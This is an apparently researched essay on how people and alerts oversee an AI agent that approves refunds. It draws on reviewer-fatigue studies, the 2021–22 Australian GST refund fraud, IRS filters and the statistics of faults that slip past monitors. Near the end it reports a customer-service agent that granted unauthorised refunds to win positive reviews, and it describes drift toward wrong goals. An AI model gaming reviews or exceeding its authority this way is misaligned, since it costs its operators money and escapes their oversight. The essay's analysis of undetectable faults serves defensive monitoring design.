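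Approving every action in advance does not guarantee careful checking. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as a standing rule for each type of action, which included spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

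The rules reduced the number of approval requests from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted actions that people blocked was 20 percentage points lower with rules. People with rules mostly chose "ask" and then approved the action. In this group, people had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Yan's figures imply that even people who decided on each action separately let through about 40% of the unwanted ones. The groups differed in more than the number of requests, so the study does not show that fewer requests made people careless. However, it is evidence against the idea that fewer interruptions automatically lead to better decisions.

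The best-known work on strain is a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, introduced in BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026). They use "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or monitoring AI too much. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the workers who used AI had experienced it, and that those using several tools or overseeing several agents were most at risk. According to Fortune (2026), workers whose AI tasks needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload.

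The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*, based on an interview with one of the study's co-authors, adds that the condition is associated with 39% more major errors. The study relied on workers' accounts of their experience and did not test whether they caught an agent's mistakes. People who work with several agents may also have harder jobs, which could cause both the fatigue and the errors.

Research on other machines gives some support to the concern about monitoring several agents at once. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review of testing methods, cites studies in which people supervised less well when they had to monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure. It also cites evidence that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails.

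Other studies describe how approval becomes a habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. Users' review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval. These reports can't show how often such habits lead to harm, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

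People catch some errors that agents miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who introduced, noticed and fixed each error in three experiments. Agents often found problems in code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. The paper counts only errors that somebody eventually caught, so it gives no detection rate.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying mostly on artificial tasks or on theory. The same criticism applies to these experiments, whose participants supervised an agent for a short session and knew they were in a study. A refund supervisor handles hundreds of similar alerts a day, for months, so a shop can't use the experiments to predict what share of wrong refunds she will catch.

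### Ranking and grouping alerts

Designers of monitoring systems reply that many of these failures come from poor displays and working conditions, which a company can change.

Ranking puts the alerts most likely to matter first. Suppose the example shop's reviewer has five hours, enough for 100 of the 409 alerts. She will see about 15 wrong approvals if she takes the alerts in order of arrival, and about 48 if she starts with the highest scores, assuming the detector's scores behave as in the earlier calculation. The shop can also rank refunds by their probability of being wrong multiplied by their amount, so that a doubtful $900 refund comes before an equally doubtful $13 one.

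In 2018, Citigroup lost $2.7 million after its staff saw an alert too late. According to the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank's monitoring software listed rejected orders without regard to size, and staff worked through them in sequence. They dealt with a rejected order to buy a large block of shares but did not see the alert for the matching sale until the market's closing auction had ended.

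Choosing the right cases for review also reduces the reviewers' work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test called READY, in which the accuracy of two AI systems on their own differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. The system that needed less review was probably better at identifying its own errors.

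Grouping combines alerts that have the same cause. If the courier's data feed fails, the reviewer should see one line, such as "300 refunds worth $18,000 lack a delivery record," with a link to the cases. The group needs this summary with the total because putting many alerts in one window is not enough, as Citigroup's 711 warnings showed.

Coding agents use a similar idea to reduce approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its coding agent makes 84% fewer requests when it is allowed to act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do. Some other agents ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. The 84% figure measures interruptions, and Yan's experiment is a reason not to treat it as a measure of safety. Grouping refunds also makes a mistaken approval more harmful,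 because one click can approve 300 refunds at once.

### Explanations

An explanation of why the software flagged or approved a refund can save the reviewer time, but it can also persuade her that a wrong decision is right. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested both effects with an agent that finds information on the web.

The improved display listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unmet or unknown, and linked each to the evidence. It also stated the agent's assumptions. Twelve employees of a technology company checked some answers with this display and others with the ordinary record of the agent's steps. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the display and 271 with the record. Their overall accuracy was nearly the same with both. When they accepted a wrong answer,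 their average confidence was 4.8 out of seven with the display and 3.6 with the record. All these estimates are uncertain because there were so few participants.

People who had accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. In an earlier test by the same team, a participant ordering a pizza read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed it, though the basket held only two. For refunds, the safest explanation is therefore one the reviewer can check against an outside record. A reason such as "Parcel not delivered" should link to the courier's own entry, and the display should make it obvious if that entry is missing.

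### Planted cases

A shop can slip invented refunds with known errors into the review queue. It doesn't pay them, and it tells the reviewer afterwards which ones she missed. Few other methods directly measure how well reviewers are doing. Reviewing 20 a day would take an hour. If she misses six of the 20, her true miss rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, but if she misses 30 of 100 over a working week, the range narrows to between 21% and 40%.

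Planted cases may also improve attention. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. Short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped, and the benefit carried over to later periods when targets were rare. Twenty planted refunds spread over a day would not have the same effect, because they would raise the share of errors in the queue only from 15% to 19%. A ten-minute session in which half the cases are wrong would be closer to the practice periods that worked.

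Dissanayake and colleagues found weaker evidence for the same conclusion. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. The share of hidden mistakes they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they targeted their checks better. Since everyone received the feedback, practice alone might explain some of the gain.

The alertness that follows an obvious failure may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though the second figure comes from only six people. Planted cases also test only errors that someone has thought of, so a reviewer can score well on them and still miss a new kind of fault.

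### Rotation

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating the people who supervise agents and training them to recognise fatigue. It is a position paper and does not test these measures. The older evidence on rotation is mixed. The men Mackworth tested kept up their performance when they alternated half-hours of watching and rest, but the English screening trial found no decline in performance for rotation to prevent.

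Frequent short breaks take little time, so a shop can reasonably adopt them even on this evidence. Handing the queue to a different team is riskier. Citigroup's 284 alerts reached a desk that did not normally monitor those orders and had taken over only minutes before. A reviewer covering for a colleague needs to have worked on the same queue recently and to know which alerts are still open when she takes over.

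## Holding payments after an alert, and the Australian refund fraud of 2021–22

When an alert is correct, the software keeps making wrong payments until someone stops it. The best way to stop it depends on how much the fault costs per hour and how many honest customers would have to wait for their refunds.

### Six responses

From mildest to most severe, a shop can respond in these ways:

| Response | What the shop does | Fault it suits | Effect on honest customers |
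|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Reads the records of some affected refunds while payments continue | An odd figure with no known cause | None |
| Hold payments | Delays approved refunds so that staff can still cancel them | A suspicious refund or group of refunds | Customers in that group wait |
| Lower a cap | Requires a person's approval above a smaller amount | Inflated amounts | Buyers of expensive goods wait |
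| Send cases to people | Takes one kind of request away from the software | Wrong decisions on that kind of request | They wait if there are too few reviewers |
| Roll back the software | Restores an earlier version of the model, its instructions or its rules | A fault that began with an update | Little, if the old version worked |
| Pause all refunds | Stops every payment | A large fault, or one of unknown extent | Everyone waits |

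A supervisor doesn't have to try these in order. If the fault is large, she can pause everything first and investigate afterwards.

Lowering a cap does little against a fault in ordinary refunds. If the example shop's software approved every request, lowering the cap from $2,000 to $200 would hold back about a quarter of the wrong payments by value and only 4% by number.

Human review requires enough reviewers to keep up with the claims. Reviewing the shop's 2,000 daily claims for missing parcels would take 100 hours. Three reviewers working eight hours each could decide 480, so another 1,520 customers would join the queue every day.

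A rollback helps only if a recent change caused the fault. It can't repair a courier's broken data feed, and a shop that rents its AI agent may have no older version to restore. Staff also have to know which change to reverse. Knight Capital's staff made their trading fault worse by removing new code from the seven servers that had it.

### What a slow response costs

The loss from a fault depends on how fast it wastes money and how long it lasts:

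loss = hourly excess × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

The hourly excess is the value of the wrong refunds that the fault adds each hour. If the example shop's software starts approving every request, it pays 3,000 extra refunds a day. At $60 each, these cost $180,000 a day, or $7,500 an hour.

This fault is easy to detect. The shop could set an alert for 40 approvals in a row, which would go off about six minutes after the fault began. If each request normally has a separate 70% chance of approval, a run that long happens by accident only about once every 17 months. The loss then depends almost entirely on what happens after the alert:

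| After the alert | Detect | Decide | Stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software pauses payments by itself | 6 minutes | 0 | 0 | $750 |
| A supervisor checks ten cases and presses a pause button | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 0 | $4,500 |
| She checks ten cases but needs an engineer to pause payments | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 hours | $34,500 |
| The alert arrives by email at noon on Saturday, and nobody reads it until nine on Monday | 6 minutes | 45 hours | 0 | $338,000 |

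The same problem occurred on a smaller scale during the weekend when the courier's feed failed. Excess refunds came to $1,250 an hour, and most of the $60,000 loss came after the supervisor had noticed the rise.

A hold on every refund gives the shop more time, because staff can cancel a wrong refund until the hold ends:

loss = hourly excess × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop − length of the hold)

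If the result is negative, the shop loses nothing. With a two-hour hold, the supervisor who took 36 minutes would prevent the whole loss, and the one who needed an engineer would cut her loss from $34,500 to $19,500. Someone still has to sort the held refunds. In 36 minutes the faulty software approves about 250 requests, 75 of them wrongly. Checking them all by hand would take more than 12 hours, so it would be better to run them through the repaired software.

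### The cost to honest customers

Stopping payments also delays refunds that customers are owed. This table compares the two effects for three faults at the example shop, assuming that its usual approvals are correct:

| Fault | Refunds stopped | Loss avoided per hour | Correct refunds delayed per hour | Loss avoided per correct refund delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software approves everything | All | $7,500 | 292 | $26 |
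| The courier's feed fails | All | $1,250 | 292 | $4.30 |
| The courier's feed fails | Missing parcels only | $1,250 | 58 | $21 |
| The software wrongly approves 50 lamp refunds a day | All | $125 | 292 | $0.43 |
| The software wrongly approves 50 lamp refunds a day | Lamps only | $125 | 15 | $8.60 |

The last column shows the break-even point. Pausing all refunds because of the lamp fault is worthwhile only if delaying an honest customer costs less than 43 cents. If one delayed customer in five writes to the shop, and each message takes $5 of staff time, the average delay costs $1. Pausing all refunds would then cost more than it saved, but holding only lamp refunds would save much more than it cost.

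That $1 doesn't include any harm to the customer from the delay. An hour's delay hardly matters if the bank transfer takes three days anyway, but a month's delay can be serious for someone who needs the money for rent. So a hold should have a time limit, and the shop should decide beforehand whether to pay or keep holding a refund that nobody has reviewed by then.

Automatic pauses are reasonable when false alarms are rare and the pause is short. If the alert for 40 approvals in a row went off by accident, a half-hour pause would delay about 150 correct refunds by 30 minutes at most.

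### How the Australian fraud worked

In 2021 and 2022, the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) paid a large number of fraudulent refunds even though its software checked every claim before payment. The claims were for goods and services tax (GST), a 10% tax on most sales. Businesses collect GST from their customers and pay it on their own purchases, and they can claim a refund if they have paid more than they collected. For example, a new carpenter with no customers yet who spends $110,000 on a van and tools, including $10,000 in GST, is owed $10,000. (All sums in the Australian case are in Australian dollars.)

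The fraudsters registered fake businesses, often in their own names, and reported purchases they had never made. Social media posts spread the method. In its first public warning, in May 2022, the ATO acknowledged that some people might have thought they were getting a loan or a disaster payment.

On paper, a fake business with large purchases and few sales can look like the honest carpenter's business. But some of the claims were far-fetched. The ATO's *Operation Protego*, a web page about the investigation and the resulting court cases, describes a woman who said she ran a beauty business. Between October 2021 and May 2022 she sent in 17 statements reporting more than $4.4 million in purchases, and she received $269,000. The ATO's checks blocked some claims. One man sent in 28 false statements in 2021 but received refunds for only six.

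### Nine months of warnings

The fullest account of the case is the ANAO's *Australian Taxation Office’s Management and Oversight of Fraud Control Arrangements* (2024), an audit by the Australian National Audit Office. It lists several early signs of the fraud:

| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | Tip-offs about GST refund fraud increase |
| November 2021 | Registrations of new businesses increase |
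| December 2021 | Banks begin to report more suspicious refunds |
| January 2022 | New risk models flag a growing number of refunds |

Tip-offs from the public and the ATO's own staff were the earliest sign. Staff who read them every day noticed the rise in November, four months after it began. In the year to June 2022, the ATO received 2,280 tip-offs about GST fraud, up from 170 the year before. Tip-offs of all kinds fell from 52,580 to 43,020 over that period, so a chart of the total would have shown an improvement.

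The bank reports came through an established channel. A bank that notices a suspicious refund tells the Reserve Bank of Australia, which passes the case to the ATO. The ATO reviews it and tells the bank whether to keep or release the money. The ATO has already paid the refund by then, so this check can only recover the money.

On 8 January 2022, the ATO started using two new risk models. They gave each refund a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be incorrect, and the ATO later classed scores of 0.8 or more as high-risk. The ANAO gives the number of high-risk refunds for each month:

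| Month (2022) | Refunds scored 0.8 or above |
|---|---|
| January | 9,732 |
| February | 17,084 |
| March | 31,537 |
| April (the ATO stops all such refunds) | 35,642 |
| May | 19,758 |
| June | 13,027 |
| July | 6,813 |

The models were new, so staff had no earlier scores from live use and could not tell whether 9,732 was normal for a month. By the end of February the number had nearly doubled, and March's total was higher than January's and February's combined. The loss formula assumes a constant hourly excess, but when a fraud spreads like this, each month of delay costs more than the last.

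On 22 February, the ATO's small business division set up a group to handle the bank reports. In April the ATO launched a full response, Operation Protego. The ATO stopped all high-risk refunds, cancelled the GST registrations of businesses that showed no genuine activity, and moved about 470 staff onto the work. When it warned the public on 6 May, it was investigating about $850 million in potentially fraudulent payments to around 40,000 people.

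The ATO stopped the high-risk refunds about three months after the new models began flagging them, and nine months after tip-offs began to rise.

### Why the ATO took so long to act

The risk models flagged suspicious-looking refunds, but each division's work plan set how many cases its staff would check. A sharp rise in flagged refunds did not automatically increase the number of checks. Staff checked 17,201 refunds before payment in the year to June 2021. The models flagged almost as many in February 2022 alone. The ATO told the auditors it was "clearly apparent" after January that the suspected fraud exceeded its normal capacity.

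Before April, the ATO did not hold every high-risk refund until someone could check it. Doing so would have stopped many of the fraudulent payments even without extra staff, but honest businesses would have waited longer.

Tip-offs, registrations, bank reports and risk scores all increased within a few months, but they went to different parts of the ATO, which did not combine its divisions' data into a single view of GST fraud. Each increase had a possible innocent explanation. Registrations might have risen because more people were starting businesses, and risk scores might have risen because the new models were too sensitive. It would have been much harder to find innocent explanations for all four increases together. The ATO's risk models could not draw on tip-off data on demand until July 2023.

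The summaries that reached senior managers did not make up for this. In April 2022, the month the ATO stopped all high-risk refunds, one of its senior committees received an extract from a fraud dashboard for December 2021. It showed fraud detection in green, with "no issues arising".

The ATO's chief internal auditor concluded in 2023 that divisions had been watching for early signs, but that the organisation had no procedure for responding when those signs suggested a wider problem. One division wrote a procedure for fraud incidents in 2022, but it covered only new kinds of fraud by third parties that existing controls had missed. The ATO told the ANAO that it did not use this procedure because the refund fraud came from a known risk.

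It was also unclear who was responsible for these risks. Three GST committees discussed the question across 20 agenda items in two years without settling it.

Staff saw the tip-offs, the bank reports and the risk scores, so the attention failures described earlier, such as an overlooked line in a list of 711 warnings, don't explain this case well. For months, nobody had both a clear duty to treat these signals as a single emergency and a plan for doing so.

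### Did the ATO contain the fraud?

In its *Statement on ANAO GST performance audit* (2024), the ATO maintains that its controls are strong and that it acted "swiftly and decisively". It adds that honest start-ups need their refunds quickly. The ATO agreed to all five of the ANAO's recommendations. The ANAO was more critical, rating the ATO's methods of detecting and dealing with fraud as largely effective but its overall management of GST fraud as only partly effective.

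The monthly figures support the ATO's account of what happened after April, but the ATO did not respond quickly before then. High-risk refunds fell by 81% between April and July, although the public warning and frozen bank accounts probably discouraged some people too.

By June 2023, the ATO had stopped $2.7 billion in suspicious refunds before payment and raised $2.0 billion in tax debts against participants, not counting penalties. The $2.7 billion probably overstates the money saved, because about 30% of participants tried for a second fraudulent refund and 10% tried for a third. Some people whose claims the ATO blocked may also have asked for more than they could have received, and one suspect tried to claim $32.3 million.

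The ATO recovered little of the money after paying it out. By the end of August 2023, it had recovered $123 million, about 6% of the $2.0 billion in debts. More than half of that $123 million came from orders requiring banks to hand over money in participants' accounts. Since 57% of participants were receiving a government benefit, many probably couldn't repay what they had spent.

The ATO estimates that more than 57,000 people committed the fraud. Courts had sentenced 130 of them by August 2025, according to the ATO's *False claims, real consequences for GST fraud* (2025), and were still sentencing others in October 2026.

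Criminals had used some participants' identities without their knowledge, but the ATO can't say how many, because it handled those cases through its normal procedures and did not count them separately. The ATO also warned that legitimate businesses might have to take extra steps to get their refunds.

### Why a high strike rate can hide missed fraud

The ATO measures its refund checks by their strike rate, the percentage of completed checks that produced a result. It rose steeply during the fraud:

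| | Year to June 2021 | Year to June 2022 | Year to June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before payment | 17,201 | 65,771 | 43,103 |
| Strike rate before payment | 39.8% | 81.8% | 89.4% |
| Strike rate after payment | 2.2% | 24.7% | 63.0% |

A strike rate is close to precision, since it shows how often the ATO was right to check a refund. But a "result" can include more than fraud. It can be a correction to an honest mistake, and it doesn't have to change the tax the business owes.

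The rate also leaves out every refund the ATO did not check. Suppose the example shop checks the day's 100 most suspicious refunds and finds that 80 are wrong, a strike rate of 80%. The shop missed 20 wrong approvals if the software made 100 that day, and 920 if it made 1,000, but the strike rate is 80% either way.

The strike rate can rise as losses grow. When fraud spreads but staff can check only a fixed number of cases, both the cases they check and the refunds they don't are more likely to be fraudulent. The ATO's pre-payment strike rate doubled in the year it paid hundreds of millions of dollars to fraudsters. To estimate how much fraud its models miss, the ATO would have to check some refunds at random, including ones with low scores.

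The strike rate gives a rough idea of the burden on honest businesses. In the year to June 2022, about 18% of checks before payment, covering roughly 12,000 refunds, found nothing.

### Tax refund filters in the United States

The US tax office, the IRS, generally holds every refund that its identity-theft filters select. This protects public money even when staff are busy, but it leaves honest people waiting.

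The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads a service within the IRS that helps taxpayers, reported that the IRS suspended 2.6 million returns on suspicion of identity theft in the 2026 filing season and another 896,000 on suspicion of other fraud (*Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The identity-theft figure was up from 2.1 million the year before (National Taxpayer Advocate, 2025). As described earlier, 52% of the returns that the filters selected in 2024 were legitimate, the latest figure available. If that share has not changed, about 1.35 million of the 2.6 million returns belonged to honest taxpayers.

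The IRS tries to release legitimate refunds without involving the taxpayer. TIGTA, the office that audits the IRS, reports that staff resolved 955,000 selections this way between the start of 2024 and November 2025. Each week the IRS also releases returns that further analysis shows are unlikely to be fraudulent. A shop could likewise release held refunds when new evidence arrives, such as a late scan from its warehouse.

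Other taxpayers have to prove their identity. TIGTA did not measure how long this takes, and the 13-day average wait excludes it. IRS managers say most people do it online. Those who need to phone may struggle to get through. In the 2026 season, only 19% of the 2.4 million calls to the line for these cases reached a member of staff.

About 1.1 million refunds took longer than the IRS's normal processing time, counting returns suspended for any reason, including arithmetic errors and missing information. The average wait was about 5.5 weeks. The average refund that season was $3,275, and the National Taxpayer Advocate writes that some people with frozen returns needed the money for rent, food or medical bills.

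Failing to hold a fraudulent return can also harm the honest taxpayer whose identity the criminal used. She may be unable to get her own refund until the IRS has sorted out her account, which takes about 20 months on average. Shops usually have a weaker reason to hold payments, because a shop that pays a false claim for a missing parcel normally loses only its own money.

Staff shortages affect the two systems differently. The ATO checked only as many refunds as its divisions had planned for, so suspicious claims beyond that number could be paid unchecked. At the IRS, a selected refund normally stays on hold, so a shortage can lengthen the wait. The IRS workforce fell by 27% between the 2025 and 2026 filing seasons. A TIGTA bulletin reports that the backlog in the IRS's main processing programs was 2 million in December 2025, up from 1.5 million a year earlier, and cites staff cuts and a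 government shutdown as causes.

The Australian strike rate of 89.4% doesn't show that the ATO's checks are more accurate than the IRS's filters. The ATO counts many kinds of correction towards that rate, and its staff were working through a wave of fraud. The IRS filters screen more than 160 million returns for one rare crime, so we should expect a large share of their alerts to be false.

### An escalation plan for the example shop

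After the Australian fraud, the ANAO recommended that the ATO prepare a plan for large fraud events. The plan should bring early warnings together and specify what triggers a response and who has the authority to start one. It should also prioritise stopping further losses, cover the recovery of money and set criteria for judging whether the response worked.

The example shop could write a much shorter plan on the same lines:

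| Trigger | Who decides | First action | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software approves 40 requests in a row | The software | Pause all refunds and phone the supervisor | The software phones the operations manager after 30 minutes, and the pause continues |
| A product's approval rate is four standard deviations too high, at a cost of at least $500 a day | The supervisor on duty | Hold refunds for that product and check ten cases | The hold starts automatically after an hour |
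| Two independent sources, such as a bank and a customer, report the same problem within a week | The operations manager | Compare the cases the same day | The supervisor can hold the affected refunds herself |
| Staff can't review all the flagged refunds within a day | The operations manager | Move more people to the queue | After two days, the shop pays refunds under $100 and keeps holding the rest |

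The $100 limit in the last row is a compromise between the Australian and American approaches. About 84% of the shop's refunds are below $100, but they make up only half the refund value. If the flagged refunds have a similar mix of amounts, most customers would wait no more than two days, and the shop would keep control of half the money. The limit would work badly against a fraud made up of many small claims, so the operations manager needs the power to suspend it.

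The shop can rehearse the plan by triggering a false alert at an inconvenient time, such as a Saturday evening, and measuring how long staff take to decide and how long the pause takes to take effect. If the two steps take four hours in total, a fault that makes the software approve every request would cost the shop $30,000 after the alert.

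## Errors that look like normal refunds

The Australian Taxation Office was able to stop much of the 2022 fraud because its risk models had flagged thousands of refunds. But some errors raise no flag because the amounts and customer histories are ordinary and the daily totals stay at their usual level. A supervisor who reads every alert will still miss these errors, and a better alert formula may not help.

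### Why an alert can miss an error completely

A short argument explains the problem:

1. Whether an alert goes off depends only on the features that the shop records, such as the amount, the reason for the request and the day's approval rate.
2. Some errors leave the distribution of those features unchanged, meaning that every combination of values occurs as often as before.
3. Therefore the alert goes off equally often with or without these errors.

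Suppose two customers of the example shop each report a missing parcel worth $36. One never received it, but the other did. In both cases the courier recorded "left at front door", and neither customer has made a claim before. Any rule that flags the dishonest claim, whether it is a fixed threshold or a large neural network, will also flag the honest one because it gets the same data for both. A rule that picks cases partly by chance is equally likely to pick either claim.

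In symbols, X stands for the recorded features and g for the rule that turns them into an alert (1) or no alert (0). If X has the same distribution with and without the error, then:

P(g(X) = 1 | error) = P(g(X) = 1 | no error)

When wrong refunds look like normal ones, a refund that triggers an alert is no more likely to be wrong than one picked at random. If 1% of all refunds are wrong, 1% of the flagged refunds will be wrong too, whatever the alert threshold.

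The conclusion follows from the premises, but how often errors leave the data unchanged is still an open question. Wrong refunds rarely produce exactly the same data as correct ones, but a close match is enough to make alerts almost useless. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. An alert is an event, so its rates for wrong and correct refunds can't differ by more than this distance. If the distance is two percentage points, a detector that flags 5% of correct refunds can flag at most 7% of wrong ones. If 1% of refunds are wrong, at most 1.4% of the detector's alerts would be for wrong refunds.

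Averaging over many days can reveal a small change in the approval rate. If ten extra wrong approvals a day raise the rate to 70.1%, the change is almost impossible to see in one day's figure, but the average over about 190 days would be three standard deviations above the baseline. By then the shop would have lost $114,000. If the errors don't change the rate at all, a longer average won't reveal them.

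### When more data helps

Recording more about each claim often helps, since two claims that match on ten features may differ on the eleventh. Suppose again that 42 of the shop's 1,400 daily refunds for missing parcels are wrong, and that the courier starts sharing the position of the driver's scanner at the moment of delivery. The scanner was at the customer's door for 90% of the false claims but only 20% of the honest ones. In those honest cases, a thief took the parcel after it was delivered.

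If the shop flags every claim that has a scan at the door, it catches 38 of the 42 wrong approvals and also flags 272 correct ones, which raises precision from 3% to 12%. But the scan can't distinguish the 272 theft victims in the flagged group from the 38 people who are lying, so the same argument applies to this smaller group.

A data field added to catch these errors has to come from a source the error can't affect. If an agent misreads "final sale" as an ordinary sale and logs its own reading, the log will show a correct refund for an ordinary sale. Copying the sale type directly from the product catalogue would expose the mistake. The same problem arises in fraud if the customer supplies the data.

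Some data, such as the warehouse's check of a returned parcel, may arrive only after the shop has paid the refund. Other facts are never recorded. For example, a policy may allow refunds only for unworn clothes, but a customer may wear a dress once to a wedding and return it in perfect condition.

More data therefore solves the problem when the new feature differs between right and wrong decisions, is independent of the error and reaches the shop in time. These conditions must hold for each type of error separately. For example, the scanner's position helps with missing parcels but is irrelevant to the case of the dress.

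### Errors that cancel out

A fault at the example shop causes 200 wrong approvals and 200 wrong refusals a day, so 400 of the day's 10,000 decisions are wrong. Of the 7,000 customers who should get a refund, 6,800 do, and so do 200 of the 3,000 who should not. The shop still pays 7,000 refunds, and its approval rate is still 70%. If the amounts are similar, refund value is still $420,000, but $12,000 of that goes to people with no right to it, and the shop fails to pay $12,000 that it owes to others.

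If the errors occur at random, each request still has a 70% chance of approval, so the standard deviation of the daily approval rate also stays at 0.46 percentage points. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart would do no better than a simple control chart, because both use the same daily rate.

A simple mix-up can make wrong approvals and wrong refusals cancel exactly. The agent might sometimes swap the evidence of two customers who write at the same time. If both deserve a refund, or neither does, the swap changes neither decision. If only one does, the agent refuses her and pays the other customer, which adds one wrong approval and one wrong refusal. Two random requests differ in this way 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so about 476 swaps a day would cause the 200 errors of each kind. Those swaps would involve fewer than one request in ten.

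Breaking the approval rate down by group can reveal the fault if the wrong approvals and wrong refusals fall in different groups. If all the wrong approvals are for missing parcels and all the wrong refusals are for returned goods, the approval rate for missing parcels rises from 70% to 80%, while the rate for returned goods falls from 75% to 71.7%. A control chart for each group would show these changes, of about ten and six standard deviations, on the first day. But if the agent swaps evidence only between customers with the same type of request, the rate for each type stays the same.

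A steady average can hide harm to people as well as financial losses. Naveed and colleagues describe a recommendation system whose measured accuracy holds steady while its results get worse for a legally protected group. A refund agent could similarly refuse more customers who write poor English and approve more of those who write well, without changing the overall approval rate. A breakdown by language would show this only if the shop recorded how customers write.

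### Slow drift

In another fault, the approval rate rises from 70% to 72% over 100 days, or 0.02 percentage points a day. Each day the software wrongly approves two more requests than the day before. By day 100 it wrongly approves 200 requests a day, which costs $12,000 a day.

Suppose the shop compares each day with a moving average, as Shukla's method does. With a weight of 0.25, the distance between the new rate and the average stops growing at 0.08 points, because the average makes up a quarter of it each day and a quarter of 0.08 is 0.02, exactly the daily rise. After each update the average is therefore only 0.06 points behind. Leaving out random variation, the figures are:

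| Day | Approval rate | Moving average | Wrong approvals that day | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.5% | 70.44% | 50 | $39,000 |
| 50 | 71.0% | 70.94% | 100 | $153,000 |
| 75 | 71.5% | 71.44% | 150 | $342,000 |
| 100 | 72.0% | 71.94% | 200 | $606,000 |

The gap of 0.06 points is about an eighth of the normal daily variation, so the drift would almost never trigger an alert based on that variation. The loss would keep growing as long as the drift continued.

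This drift does change the recorded data, so a CUSUM that compares each day's approval rate with a fixed baseline of the original 70% would usually send an alert within three or four weeks, after a loss of roughly $30,000 to $50,000. If the approval rate normally varies by 1.5 points a day, as it may in a real shop, the alert would take about seven or eight weeks and the loss would be at least $145,000.

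A fixed baseline also triggers an alert when the correct approval rate rises, for example because customers gradually buy more clothes and fewer lamps. Adjusting the baseline for the product mix rules out this explanation but not others, such as a courier slowly becoming less reliable.

Drift of this kind can start when customers share a phrase that persuades the agent, when the agent treats its own earlier generous refunds as a precedent, or when it pursues the wrong goal. In March 2026, a CNBC article by Barbara Booth described a customer-service agent that may be a real example of the last cause. According to Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, which summarises the article, the agent granted unauthorised refunds to get positive reviews. The summary doesn't name the company or give dates or the number of refunds.

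Without those details, we cannot tell whether an alert on the approval rate would have caught the fault. If a similar agent at the example shop approved 200 extra requests on its first day, the rate would jump to 72%, more than four standard deviations above normal. If its extra approvals instead grew by two a day, the figures would match the table above. In either case the shop's review scores would probably improve, so they would not alert a manager to the fault.

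Market Realist's *Expert warns AI’s biggest issue isn’t the mass layoffs* (2026), citing CNBC, quotes Noe Ramos, an executive at the software company Agiloft. Speaking about AI systems in general, she said that "because nothing crashes, it can take time before anyone realizes it's happening." This is plausible, but it is an expert's opinion, not a measurement of how long such faults last.

Virtuwise's summary also mentions a drinks manufacturer whose system made too many cans because it did not recognise the holiday labels on them. That mistake should be easier to detect, since the daily count of cans would rise well above its usual level. An unauthorised refund adds to a count of 7,000 refunds a day, most of them legitimate.

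### A fault present from the start

The example shop estimates its baseline from the software's own first months of decisions. Suppose a misread rule has caused 300 wrong approvals a day since launch. The correct approval rate is 67%, but the shop has only ever recorded 70%, so it sets the control chart's limits at 68.6% and 71.4%. The fault costs $18,000 a day, or about $6.6 million a year, and never triggers an alert because the baseline already includes the wrong approvals.

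Repairing the rule does trigger an alert, because the approval rate drops to 67%, more than six standard deviations below the chart's baseline. A supervisor who doesn't know about the repair may conclude that the new version is wrongly refusing customers and restore the old one.

Detectors that learn from past decisions have the same weakness. If wrong approvals are among the examples of normal refunds, the detector will learn to treat similar refunds as normal. More months of data only make its estimate of the faulty rate more precise.

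The shop needs a baseline that doesn't come from the software. If staff approved 67% of requests before the launch, the three-point difference may be a sign of an error, but staff make mistakes too, and the mix of requests may have changed. To find the misread rule, someone has to compare individual decisions with the policy.

### Wrong refusals and unpaid promises

Many shops worry mainly about paying too much and set alerts only for high figures. These alerts don't catch wrong refusals, which lower the figures. At the example shop, 200 wrong refusals a day with no other errors reduce the approval rate to 68%. This is more than seven standard deviations below the upper limit of 71.4%, so the alert is even less likely to go off than on a day without any fault.

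A lower limit at 68.6% would have about a 90% chance of revealing this fault on the first day. But a shop may not treat a fall as urgent, since it pays out $12,000 a day less and its accounts look better. Some customers also won't complain. If the agent tells a customer that her return period has ended, she may believe it and give up.

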